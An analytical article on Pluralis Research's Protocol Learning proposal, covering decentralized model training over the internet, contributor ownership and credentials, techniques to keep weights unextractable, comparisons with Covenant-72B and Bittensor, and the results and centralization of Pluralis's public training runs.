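# Protocol Learning: Pluralis Research's proposed third path between closed and open AI

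## Why does Pluralis say AI needs a third path?

The company Pluralis Research studies ways for many separate computer owners to train a large AI model together over the internet. Alexander Long, a machine-learning researcher, founded it and began the work in December 2023. Its central proposal is Protocol Learning, in which outside contributors lend hardware to train and serve a model and share ownership in proportion to what they put in, but none of them ever holds the whole model. Long presents this as an alternative to the two usual arrangements, in which a company either keeps its model to itself or publishes it for anyone to download.

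### Weights and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of text, measure its errors, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce those errors, again and again. Anyone with all the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

In 2024, Long put the cost of training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips to train the largest version of Llama 3, which has about 400 billion weights.

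A company that has paid such a bill can keep the model closed, holding the weights on its own servers and selling access through an interface. Customers send in text and get text back, without access to the weights. Or the company can publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run this open-weight model privately, train it further, or serve it to customers. The developer often still keeps the training data and training code secret.

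Engineers divide training among machines in several ways, including data parallelism and pipeline parallelism. In data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the weights and trains on its own share of the data. The machines then average their corrections to keep the copies synchronized. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers. Corrections pass back through the machines in reverse order, and no machine needs the full set of weights.

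Data parallelism gives every participant a copy of the model, so it cannot produce a model that nobody can copy. Long's plan therefore depends on splitting the model itself over ordinary internet connections. Long says all but one of the researchers who heard the idea in December 2023 disagreed with it.

### The founding essays

Long set out the case in three essays and a position paper. *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), which Pluralis published in July, answers the practical objections that connections are too slow, home devices too small, costs too high, and that too few machines would join. It deals with training by volunteers, and the October essay, *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (2024), takes up payment. The December position paper, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), condenses the argument and adds an analysis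 of the risks. *A Third Path* (2025), published in March, was written for a wider audience and announced the company's funding.

That funding totaled $7.6 million, in a round led by the venture capital firms Union Square Ventures and CoinFund. Long calls it a seed round, while Weiss (2025), in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*, says the total includes both pre-seed and seed money. The investors received equity and a warrant for any cryptocurrency Pluralis might issue. The company had no product at the time, and Long told Weiss that investors had backed the team.

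Long's background is in mainstream machine learning. Long's older personal web page lists a master's degree from the Technical University of Munich, a 2021 doctorate from UNSW in Australia on external memory for neural networks, and a job as an applied scientist at Amazon. Weiss reports that Long spent more than three years there. Seven other computer scientists had joined Pluralis by March 2025.

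### From free weights to paid contributors

Long starts from the premise that open-weight AI depends on rich companies. A volunteer programmer can improve an ordinary open-source program with just time and skill, but nobody can build the next Llama that way. Outsiders cannot see Llama's training data or take part in training its successor, and even if they could, they would still need millions of dollars for a training run. So the open ecosystem needs at least one very large company (or a state) to keep giving away a competitive model.

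Long then argues that companies will inevitably stop giving models away. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has to recover the money, and Long expects companies to eventually extract more from users than they spent on training. Publishing the weights also exposes companies to more legal liability as they turn from public to private data. Long makes an exception for early models, since giving them away is a good way to win over developers, and the December paper adds that this holds for a company "lagging in overall model capability".

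Grants could pay for models instead, as they did for BLOOM, which Long calls the most successful example. About 1,000 researchers from more than 70 countries built it. Its final training run took 117 days and cost roughly 3 million euros, and the group released everything. Long objects that whoever allocates the grant decides which research happens. Grant-makers may also lack enough computing power as models grow, and a grant pays for one model without providing income to fund the next.

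The remaining option is volunteers, whose computing power Long compares with Meta's. Folding@home, a project in which people's home computers simulate proteins, peaked in March 2020 at 1.2 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second), with over two million devices connected. Meta alone planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, with a theoretical peak of about 350 exaFLOPS. The ratio of nearly 300 is rough, because the two figures use different numerical precision and one is a measured peak while the other is theoretical. But the gap is far too wide for these differences to change the conclusion that the volunteers had much less computing power than Meta planned to own.

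Long argues that money can close the gap, citing Bitcoin as evidence. Bitcoin miners run machines around the clock for a reward. By the estimate Long uses, they drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times the 0.24 gigawatts that Meta's 350,000 chips would draw at full power. This is good evidence that payment can assemble hardware on a huge scale without a central owner. It is weaker evidence for Protocol Learning in particular, because miners receive a coin they can sell the same day, while contributors to a training run would receive a share in an unfinished model, which Long concedes is worthless at the start.

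Long objects to paying contributors a fixed rate because the person designing the model would have to raise the capital first, which brings back the dependence on wealthy backers. Contributors on a fixed rate would also have no stake in the quality of the model, and some would submit junk calculations if they could get away with it. Long also objects to the fees on small cross-border payments, though paying in an existing digital currency would largely remove that problem. Long therefore concludes that contributors should own the model jointly and earn from its later use. That works only if nobody can take the weights and serve the model more cheaply elsewhere, which is why Protocol Learning needs them sealed.

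### The Standard Oil analogy

In *A Third Path*, Long argues that AI could be monopolized even if models are becoming a cheap commodity, and compares it with Standard Oil. When that company started, kerosene cost 26 cents a gallon and varied in quality. Thirty years later the price was 5 cents, the quality was uniform, and Standard Oil had, in Long's words, "a complete monopoly". It gained that monopoly by controlling distribution through secret deals with the railroads. Long thinks AI is in a worse position because the big technology companies already own the distribution, and people will use whichever model is built into their software if the models are roughly equal.

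The Standard Oil example shows that prices can fall while ownership is concentrated, so cheap models would not by themselves prove that the market is healthy. Long goes further and says that commoditisation "usually" brings the opposite of competition. One company's history cannot support that, and many commodities, such as wheat, have very many producers. The analogy is also weakened by the fact that any cloud company can copy an open-weight model and compete to serve it, whereas nobody could copy a Standard Oil refinery.

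The point about distribution is stronger, but it also applies to Pluralis, because a model owned by thousands of contributors would not come built into phones or office software.

### Have free releases stopped?

In October 2024, Long wrote that giving away such expensive models "is unsustainable and will not continue". The prediction is hard to refute because the essay sets no date, but two years later the releases have continued and the models have become much larger.

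In early November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times the largest Llama 3. Long's exception for laggards concerned capability, so it does not fit Moonshot comfortably either. When the model appeared in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. One could still argue that Moonshot publishes weights because it lags in customers and computing power.

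Alibaba went the other way in the same month. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November with closed weights, selling access through its own cloud and apps, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) adds that Alibaba promised to release smaller versions. Closed weights were the usual practice for the Max line. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), the previous model, Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first in the line with public weights.

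Companies that publish their weights earn money mostly by selling access to the same models on their own servers. Interconnected's July 2026 analysis, *Kimi's Tightrope*, reports that Moonshot's first model was closed and drew so little interest that the company opened the later ones, which then won users abroad. But other companies can host an open model and keep the revenue, so Moonshot has tightened its terms. According to Willison (2026), the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large businesses to display the model's name. Under the Kimi K3 licence a year later, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement before any commercial use.

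In August 2026, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google through those agreements, according to a Reuters report relayed in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals with US Tech Giants*. The talks were at an early stage.

Chinese AI companies' revenues are growing quickly. According to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a September 2026 report on Moonshot's plan to list its shares, the company's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March and $300 million by mid-June. Among its Chinese rivals, MiniMax took in $117 million in the first half of the year and Zhipu 954 million yuan (about $140 million). DeepSeek reportedly took in 475 million yuan in seven months, around ten times its total for all of 2025. These figures don't measure profit. LatePost stresses that heavier use also consumes more computing power,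 and that Moonshot has to keep raising money from investors to pay for it.

Other companies don't need to profit from the model itself. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Nvidia is expanding its family of open models because it expects them to raise demand for its chips. A chip-maker could keep releasing open models for this reason for a long time.

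So the prediction has failed in its plain sense, because companies still give away models near the frontier. A narrower version has held up better, since Long wrote of releases "for free, without constraints" and Moonshot has added constraints as its costs rose. The claim that the open ecosystem depends on a few companies' decisions also looks right, since Alibaba's users had no say in the change of policy. They keep Qwen3.8-Max, which nobody can now withdraw, but they have no right to its successor. That dependence may be enough for Long's purposes, because it is a reason to want another source of models, though a less urgent one than the imminent end of free releases would have been.

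### Is a model with sealed weights open source?

The table compares the three arrangements. The last row describes a proposal, and real runs may fall short of it.

| | Who can join training | Who holds the weights | Who is paid | Who can modify the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, and customers as far as it allows |
| Open-weight | The developer | Anyone who downloads them | The developer and other companies that host the model | Anyone with the hardware, within the licence |
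| Protocol Learning | Anyone with suitable hardware | Contributors, each with a part | Contributors and the model's designers | Contributors, by collective decision |

Long calls the arrangement in the last row "true open-source AI". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, would disagree. It published a definition for AI in late October 2024, two weeks after Long's second essay. Under that definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

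Most open-weight models fail this test because their developers don't release the data or the code, so Long is right that "open source" is the wrong name for Llama. Kimi K3 also fails because large hosting companies must ask Moonshot before hosting it. But a Protocol Learning model would fail too, because its weights would not be available.

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records outside. With Protocol Learning, no user would have the full weights, so every request would pass through other people's hardware. Few users can run the very largest models privately anyway. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and loading them would fill the memory of twenty H100s. But smaller models fit on a single machine, and their users would lose a private option they can use today. A downloaded copy also lasts as long as its owner wants it, while a protocol's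 model needs enough contributors to stay online.

Researchers would also lose access to the weights, which let outsiders trace what happens inside a model as it answers, or search for hidden behaviour that ordinary questions would not reveal. Long replies that "openness of setup" matters considerably more for interpreting a model, because a public recipe and public data guard against a developer secretly planting something harmful. Two firms that have invested in Pluralis take the same side. Union Square Ventures calls the approach "actually open", and Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, in *Our Investment in Pluralis*, argue that a training setup anyone can fork (copy and take in a new direction) is a higher standard of openness than published weights.

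This argument has some merit, because someone who can read the training data can look for poisoned examples directly, which is very hard to do from the weights alone. But knowing what went into a model is not enough to know what it learned, and Long acknowledges in the position paper that dangerous behaviour can be "emergent and undetected". A researcher would want both the data and the weights. Protocol Learning offers the data and asks people to give up the weights so that contributors can be paid. That may be a reasonable trade, but "openly trained" would describe the result more accurately than "open source".

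The freedom to fork is also less useful without the trained weights. Someone who forks an ordinary program or fine-tunes Kimi starts from a finished product, but someone who forks a Protocol Learning setup starts with untrained weights and must find the computing power for the whole run again. Long complained of the same obstacle with Llama. Long responds that a person with a credible idea could attract contributors by offering them shares in the new model, though this depends on whether those shares can be made to hold their value.

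## How could contributors own a model that none of them can copy?

In Long's plan, contributors would own a model without relying on a contract, because the network gives them the right to sell its use and nobody could use it anywhere else. In October 2024, Long described a system of credentials for selling that use. Pluralis later published a method for keeping the weights from leaking, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

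### Credentials and shares

After training, the model would stay on the contributors' machines, with several copies of each part in case some machines go offline. To use it, a person would need a credential, which works like a single-use ticket. The network would verify each contributor's training work and give out credentials in proportion to it. Contributors could sell these credentials to users at the market price. Long explains that when a user spends a credential, the network takes it back and issues a new one to the contributors, who can sell that too.

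A contributor's lasting asset is therefore the claim on future credentials. Someone with 1% of the ownership would receive one in every hundred new credentials for as long as people use the model. Long does not say how fast the network would reissue credentials, which determines how many are for sale and so affects their price. Long expects owners to keep hosting the model because they earn nothing if nobody can use it, but does not explain what happens to an owner who switches off their machine and leaves the hosting to others. In the December position paper, Long leaves the technical details to later work.

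The venture capital firm Variant describes a simpler version in *Investing in Pluralis Research*, its account of why it backed the company. Contributors would receive a cryptocurrency token that gives them a claim on the model's future revenue.

Early work in a training run is riskier because nobody yet knows whether the model will be good. Long therefore suggests giving early contributors more ownership, for example by weighting each contribution by the model's loss at the time. Loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, falls steeply at first. Suppose contributors do the first tenth of the computing at an average loss of 6 and the rest at an average loss of 3. The early work counts for 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and the later work for 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The early contributors get 0.6 out of 3.3, or about 18% of the ownership instead of 10%.

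Long would also reserve the early period for the model's designer. The designer could then earn a large share without raising much money, but would have to pay for some computing first, which should discourage half-hearted projects.

In this example, early contributors earn twice as much per unit of work as later ones. That would make up for the extra risk if about half of all runs failed after the early stage. If nine in ten failed, early contributors would need to earn ten times as much as later ones.

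### Why not pay a fixed rate?

A designer could instead pay contributors a set price for each verified calculation. Long's first objection is that the designer would need the money up front. A designer with that much money would seem to have little reason to use scattered machines unless they were cheaper than a data centre.

Long also objects to ordinary payment systems on practical grounds. They charge fees, and because machines join and leave constantly, the designer would have to track tiny sums and pay them out in batches. Contributors would also need access to banking, whereas Long wants a computer and an internet connection to be enough. Cryptocurrency would largely solve these problems too.

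Owners earn only if people use the model, so lending hardware to a run would be like placing a bet on it. Someone who knows an industry well, but not machine learning, could back a model they expect that industry to want. Contributors could also spread their hardware over several runs, including some that are unlikely to succeed, and would have a reason to promote the models afterwards.

This argument is more convincing about which models contributors would choose than about whether they would work honestly. Suppose a contributor who does a thousandth of the work and owns a thousandth of the model could save $1,000 by submitting random numbers, and that this would reduce the model's lifetime revenue by $5,000. The contributor's share of that loss would be only $5. Long claims only that owners would be less tempted to cheat, and the plan needs compute verification either way.

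Ownership also moves the risk from the designer to contributors, who must pay for electricity before the model earns anything. They could sell some of their shares early if the network allowed it, but the buyers would then be financing the run, and the plan would again depend on outside capital, though perhaps from many more people.

### What a leaked copy would do

A data centre can run a finished model more cheaply than a scattered network can, as Long acknowledges in the position paper. This is why a leak would be so damaging.

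Suppose contributors spend $100 million on training and expect to sell 50 trillion words of answers. They need to earn back $2 per million words. If running the model over the network costs another $2 per million words, they have to charge $4 to break even. A rival with a leaked copy has no training costs to recover. If its data centre can run the model for $1 per million words, it can charge $1.50 and make a profit. The contributors would lose money at that price even if they wrote off the cost of training.

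Anyone who expected participants to copy the model would have little reason to contribute. Long's 2024 definition of "unextractable" therefore requires that no group of participants can get a usable copy with less computing than it would take to train the model from scratch.

Even if nobody could copy the model, a rival could train its own version, and a public recipe makes that easier. With the numbers above, a rival that also spent $100 million on training could break even at $3, below the network's $4. So contributors would also need cheaper hardware or electricity than these invented figures assume, or a model too expensive for any rival to train.

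### Weights that keep changing

Pipeline parallelism provides some protection because each contributor holds only one stage, a few consecutive layers of the model. But someone could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had collected every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the weights so often that stages collected at different times do not work together.

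Imagine a model with two stages, each a single number, that multiplies them to get its answer. The stages start as 3 and 5, so the answer is 15. The network then doubles the first and halves the second, giving 6 and 2.5. Later it does the same again, giving 12 and 1.25. Each pair still gives 15, but a thief who copies the 6 at one moment and the 1.25 later gets 7.5.

A real stage contains matrices (grids of numbers) instead. At each boundary, the network multiplies the outgoing weights of one stage by a random matrix T and the incoming weights of the next stage by its inverse, T⁻¹. The two cancel, so the whole model behaves as before. Both stages then delete T. To combine stages from different moments, a thief would need the product of all the random matrices applied in between. That product is the number 2 in the toy example, but in the larger of the two language models that Long and colleagues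 used for their main tests, it is a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, which takes about 2.1 million independent numbers to specify.

That count applies to orthogonal matrices, the main type in the paper. They rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it, so rounding errors build up slowly.

The method works especially well on transformers, the design behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its input to its output, which makes some weights in every stage depend on the transforms at both ends. A thief therefore can't assemble the model one pair of stages at a time, and needs all the stages from almost the same moment. The moments can differ slightly because contributors see the latest transform and can use it to match stages from neighbouring moments, so newcomers would have to wait two steps before joining.

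### What the tests found

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms in a row to two finished open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion weights) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01 when the models used 32-bit numbers. With less precise 16-bit numbers, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable, but keeping a high-precision copy of each stage on disk fixed this. For the Llama model, a transform every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use.

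They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, on 1.9 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). With orthogonal transforms, the final loss was within 0.01 of ordinary training at every size, and training took 1.6% longer. This depended on Muon, a fairly new method for turning measured errors into weight changes. The widely used Adam method would not work, because it keeps a running average of squared corrections. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs, which the network needs to convert the average to match the transformed weights.

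To test how useful a mismatched set of stages would be to a thief, the team assembled a copy of the Llama model from layers with different transforms. Its perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Training it further to a perplexity of 20, close to the original's 19, took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch, and reaching 17 took at least 80%.

The 60% result falls short of the 2024 definition, which required the full training cost. Long and colleagues now use a sliding scale, dividing the cost of getting an equivalent copy by the cost of training the model in the network. They argue that a ratio above 0.1 would very likely put a large model out of reach of individual attackers and coalitions. That seems plausible for hobbyists, but less so for a big company. In the invented example, a rival would spend $60 million repairing a stolen copy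 and could break even by charging $2.20 per million words.

The 60% figure is also not a proven minimum, because it comes from one kind of repair on a model with 1 billion weights. A better method might need less. Long and colleagues also consider a direct attack that would work out the missing transforms from the intermediate results passed between stages, reducing that figure to nearly zero. They argue that the conditions for this attack would almost never arise by chance and that routine checks would catch anyone who tried to create them. They did not test those checks, and they ran all their experiments on a single machine that simulated the network.

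### Collusion and copying from answers

Changing the weights doesn't stop people who hold every stage at the same moment from copying the model, because those stages have to fit together for the model to work. Long and colleagues rule this out by assuming that any attacker or coalition has far less hardware than the network needs, and that the network assigns machines to stages at random without revealing the assignments.

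They also assume that most participants are honest, but an honest majority is not enough to prevent copying. A network with 20 stages and 10 copies of each has 200 places. Twenty people, one at each stage, could assemble the whole model while making up only a tenth of the network.

A coalition with a tenth of the machines would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting every stage in a single random assignment. If it can combine stages from neighbouring moments, the paper's formula puts the chance at about 42% across any three in a row. That figure is too high if contributors keep their places, as Long and colleagues recommend, because the formula assumes a fresh random assignment each time. With a thousandth of the machines, the chance is practically zero even under the formula. The security therefore depends heavily on attackers having only a small share of the machines.

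Random assignment is also less useful against contributors who decide to collude later, for instance because a rival offers to buy their weights. Extra copies of each stage make the network more reliable but give the buyer more people to ask. The published method does not meet Long's 2024 definition, which covered any group of participants.

A rival could also copy much of the model's ability without obtaining any weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Long and colleagues treat copying from outputs as a separate problem and do not address it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) describe distillation as a vulnerability of frontier models, and propose subtly changing how a model picks its words so that its written reasoning is less useful for training.

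Closed models have the same weakness, but their owners can also use licence terms against copying, as Long notes. A network that avoids outside enforcement would have to rely on technical measures. Contributors running the final stage would also see answers to other people's questions without buying credentials.

### Covenant-72B: paid contributors and published weights

Sealing the weights would be unnecessary if contributors could earn money from training an open model. In March 2026, another project showed that they can, at least for a while.

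*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that contributors trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Nobody needed approval to join, though the project expected each contributor to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Every contributor held a full copy of the weights. Covenant AI, the company behind the run, published the finished model and intermediate versions under the permissive Apache licence. Rewards were based on scores from a system called Gauntlet, which estimated how much each contribution improved the model.

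The rewards came through Bittensor, a blockchain network that hosts 128 AI projects called subnets. Bittensor regularly creates new units of its cryptocurrency, TAO, and each subnet also pays contributors in its own coin. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) puts the new coins going to subnets at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while the whole network's annualized revenue was just over $17 million. (Gaspar discloses owning a Bittensor data company.) These figures cover the whole network, but they suggest that most of the money for rewards comes from investors who buy the coins and from existing holders, whose share shrinks as new coins appear, and that little comes from the models' users.

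Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, was frank about this source of income. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant Labs Hosts TGIF Community Call to Reset Priorities*, Dare said the early plan was to "get to 2% emissions and just milk it", meaning to secure 2% of the newly created coins and live off them. The rewards did not last long after the run. The subnet was soon destroying nearly all the coins meant for contributors, as the trade site reported in TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*

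On 9 April, Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. Dare accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending the flow of new coins to Covenant's subnets and of keeping control over a supposedly decentralized system. Steeves denied that he could suspend the flow. He said he had sold some of the subnets' coins, which affected the flow just as anyone else's trades would, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Covenant sold all its subnet coins, and Gaspar reports that their prices fell by as much as 40% almost instantly. Contributors who had kept their pay in those coins shared the loss.

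The rewards were therefore a subsidy, and critics of Bittensor doubt that its projects could compete without one. Gaspar points out that venture capital also supports AI companies before they can cover their own costs. A subsidy paid in coins can last a long time if people keep wanting the coin. Bitcoin, Long's example of successful incentives, has paid its miners mostly in new coins since 2009. But Bittensor halves the rate at which it creates new TAO at set points, which makes the subsidy harder to sustain unless the price rises.

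Covenant-72B shows that contributors can be paid without sealing the weights. It does not show that investors would fund a frontier model this way, since the strongest model in its main comparison was Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Long's argument is more convincing if the money has to come from the model's users, because any host can compete for them when the weights are open. Even so, Moonshot sells access to its own open models, so a developer can earn something without sealed weights.

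### What have Pluralis's contributors received?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of Pluralis giving contributors any ownership, credential or payment. *What is Agora?*, about the company's current training system, lists three public runs between September 2025 and September 2026 and links to a leaderboard, but mentions no rewards. *Running Agora* lists what newcomers provide, which is an access key from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, some hardware and network settings, and optionally an email address. The listed settings do not include a cryptocurrency wallet or any other way to receive money.

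Pluralis could still use its records of who contributed to hand out shares later. On its home page, the company says that the collective should own the models. But it does not list *Unextractable Protocol Models* among the research behind Agora, and there is no sign that the public runs used the changing weights. The people who lent hardware to those runs seem to have been volunteers, so Long's central claim that a share in a future model would persuade enough people to help train it remains untested.

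## Does training over the internet work, and at what scale?

When Long first proposed splitting a model across ordinary internet connections, a senior person at a frontier lab told a friend that the idea would break "training physics". Long heard this second-hand and does not name the person, but the objection is serious because pipeline parallelism requires each machine to pass large tables of intermediate results to the next throughout training. Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora, its training system, gives the links inside a data centre as a thousand to ten thousand times faster than those between contributors.

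In *AGORA*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate the communication needed to train Pluralis-8B, the company's largest run so far. The model processes text in sequences of 4,096 tokens and represents each token as 5,120 numbers, so every stage must pass on about 21 million numbers per sequence. At 32 bits each, these numbers total 671 megabits and take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Machines in the middle stages typically needed only 0.28 seconds for the calculation, so they would have spent most of their time waiting.

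Sending a hundredth as much data would take about 0.03 seconds. The objection therefore holds for ordinary models, and Pluralis avoided it by changing the model.

### How to send a hundredth of the data

Because each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, Pluralis can shrink the data by restricting what a layer may add. If each token were a point in a room that each layer moves, it would normally take three numbers to give its new position. But if the layers could only move it parallel to the floor, two would be enough, because its height would already be known. A subspace network does the same with about 51 directions instead of 5,120.

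The 51 directions are the columns of a matrix U, which all the stages share. Pluralis writes each layer's output weights as a product ZUᵀ and trains only Z, so the layer cannot add anything outside those directions. To send its table X, a stage first subtracts a fixed table T that depends only on the input text and that the receiver also has. It then sends (X − T)U, which has 51 numbers per token. The receiver multiplies this by Uᵀ and adds T back to recover X.

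The transfer loses no information, but the restriction could still make the model worse. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the company's earlier research found subspace networks performed about as well as ordinary transformers at 8 billion parameters, and that outsiders reproduced the method at 1 billion.

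Several machines each hold a copy of the same stage and train on different text, so their weights drift apart. Averaging all the weights after every step would take too long, since sending a single full-size layer over a 200-megabit connection takes nearly a minute. In Pluralis-8B, the machines averaged a different 5% of their weights every 20 steps, covering the whole stage every 400 steps. This works because weights change very little from one step to the next.

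The machines keep training while the averaging runs in the background. Suppose a weight on one machine is 10 when a round begins, and the average across all the copies is 9. By the time the average arrives, training has moved the local weight to 10.5. Overwriting it with 9 would discard the latest training, so the machine instead adds the difference between the average and the starting weight, −1, and gets 9.5.

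### The public runs

Pluralis first tried training in public with Node0-7.5B in September 2025. Snewin reports that more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards took part, and the model trained on 36.6 billion tokens. The machines exchanged compressed corrections at every step, but these exchanges often failed. Sometimes a machine averaged with only 10% of its peers.

Pluralis-8B trained from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues report about 500 billion training tokens, while Pluralis gives 531.8 billion on its website. Over the run, 330 contributor machines took part, but Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, while training mostly stayed at about 170,000 tokens a second. Many contributors leaving at once disrupted training around step 40,000, but the loss recovered within a few thousand steps without human intervention.

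The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of theoretical chip performance as an H100 cluster training a Llama model of similar size. That is a good result for scattered, unreliable machines, but the run was small. An H100 in a cluster would process roughly 6,700 tokens a second, according to the baseline on Pluralis's public dashboard, so about 25 H100s could have matched the whole network.

Much of the hardware was also better than most people have at home. The median contributor machine had 504 gigabytes of memory and a 703-megabit download connection. By late June, 35% of the machines connected at any time used the L40S, a data-centre GPU. Pluralis says its runs combine home computers with machines from cloud providers and rental marketplaces. The run is therefore better evidence for training over the public internet than for training on typical home computers.

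To test whether using scattered machines had harmed training, Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster. Its loss was slightly lower. Both runs used the same compression and sparse averaging, but the reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, while the public run continued to 60,000. The comparison therefore measures the effect of unreliable machines over the first 45% of training. It doesn't measure the effect of compression, because both runs used it.

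Avraham and colleagues give no benchmark scores. They explain that they judged the run by its loss because they were not trying to build a state-of-the-art model. The dashboard's panel for benchmark results was still empty on 19 May. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a similar model, gives a rough idea of the performance to expect from this much computing. It has 10 billion weights, and Prime Intellect trained it over the internet with about twice as much computing as Pluralis-8B. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), INTELLECT-1 would score about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model.

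Pluralis-13B followed in September 2026 and trained on only 62.4 billion tokens. Pluralis calls it a "systems test" of a new design. In Pluralis-8B, machines sent their results to coordinating programs called trainers, which forwarded them to the next stage. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes the new design, in which machines send results directly to each other. They also average the copies of each stage every 5 steps instead of 20. Avraham and colleagues had suggested more frequent averaging after finding that the copies drifted apart faster than their average moved.

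In late November, Pluralis-13B was still the latest entry on the company's list of previous runs, although Pluralis said on its home page that open runs were under way. The company has also used Macs for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. But according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, every Mac receives the full weights, so this did not test a model split across machines.

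### How much did Pluralis-8B depend on Pluralis?

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis trained the first 5,000 steps alone. After that, it ran the first and last of the seven stages alone, with 8 and 16 machines respectively, and kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. Only its machines calculated the averages. Its central service decided who could join and assigned them to a stage. Its machines also regularly saved copies of the stages to cloud storage.

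Pluralis's 24 machines in the first and last stages supplied 30% of the run's theoretical computing power during its fastest period. Each provided about 504 trillion calculations a second. If Pluralis's other 20 machines were equally powerful, the company supplied about 56% of the total.

Avraham and colleagues also write that no single party ever has the full weights, which is hard to reconcile with this setup. Pluralis had at least four machines in every stage, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model at any time. Snewin describes wanting to move saved copies into ordinary training software for testing and further training, which would involve putting the stages together.

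Contributors could not have done the same because they never held the first or last stage. So Pluralis's control of those two stages, rather than the changing weights described in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, probably kept the model from them. Avraham and colleagues mention no plan to publish the weights.

The new design relies less on the operator to move data, since trainers no longer carry every result between stages, but more on the operator to keep records. In Pluralis-8B, the machines kept a shared directory, distributed across the network, of which machines were online and how far each had got. Lookups became 9 to 10 times slower when contributors joined. The new design keeps these records in a central service on Pluralis's own infrastructure. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it takes the system further from Long's goal of a network that needs no operator.

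### Who checks the work?

Shared ownership does not remove the temptation to submit junk calculations, so the network has to check contributors' work. In the December 2024 position paper, Long considers two kinds of compute verification. In the ideal version, each contributor would attach a proof that it had done the calculation correctly. The proof would have to take little compute to produce and check, and be much smaller than the result. Nobody had an effective method for frontier models. One difficulty is that machines doing the same calculation correctly get slightly different answers, because they round and add numbers in different ways.

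The other option is to require a deposit from contributors. The network recalculates a sample of their work, and anyone whose answer is too far off loses the deposit. Suppose faking a piece of work saves $1 and the network checks one piece in 50. A cheat would gain an average of $49 for every deposit lost, so any deposit above $49 would make cheating unprofitable on average. The checks would add only about 2% to the computing. But contributors would need spare money as well as hardware, and small deliberate errors could pass because the checks have to allow for rounding.

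Agora uses neither method. When a machine asks to join, Pluralis checks its hardware and connection and confirms that it is running the official software unmodified. The company then monitors the figures that machines report about themselves, and it can ban a contributor that misbehaves. But Avraham and colleagues say the operator has no direct way to confirm that a machine is doing its work. In May 2026, Pluralis still listed defences against hostile contributors as "not yet implemented".

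This was apparently enough for Pluralis-8B, where contributors seem to have had no financial reason to cheat. The dashboard ranked them by how much they contributed, but a high rank gives people much less reason to cheat than a share in a valuable model would.

### Could paid contributors outgrow any company?

Long expects payment to attract so much hardware that a network could train larger models than any company could. The main evidence is a comparison with Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 70 times as much electricity as Meta's 350,000 H100s would. Long made this comparison as early as July 2024 and describes the ratio as two orders of magnitude.

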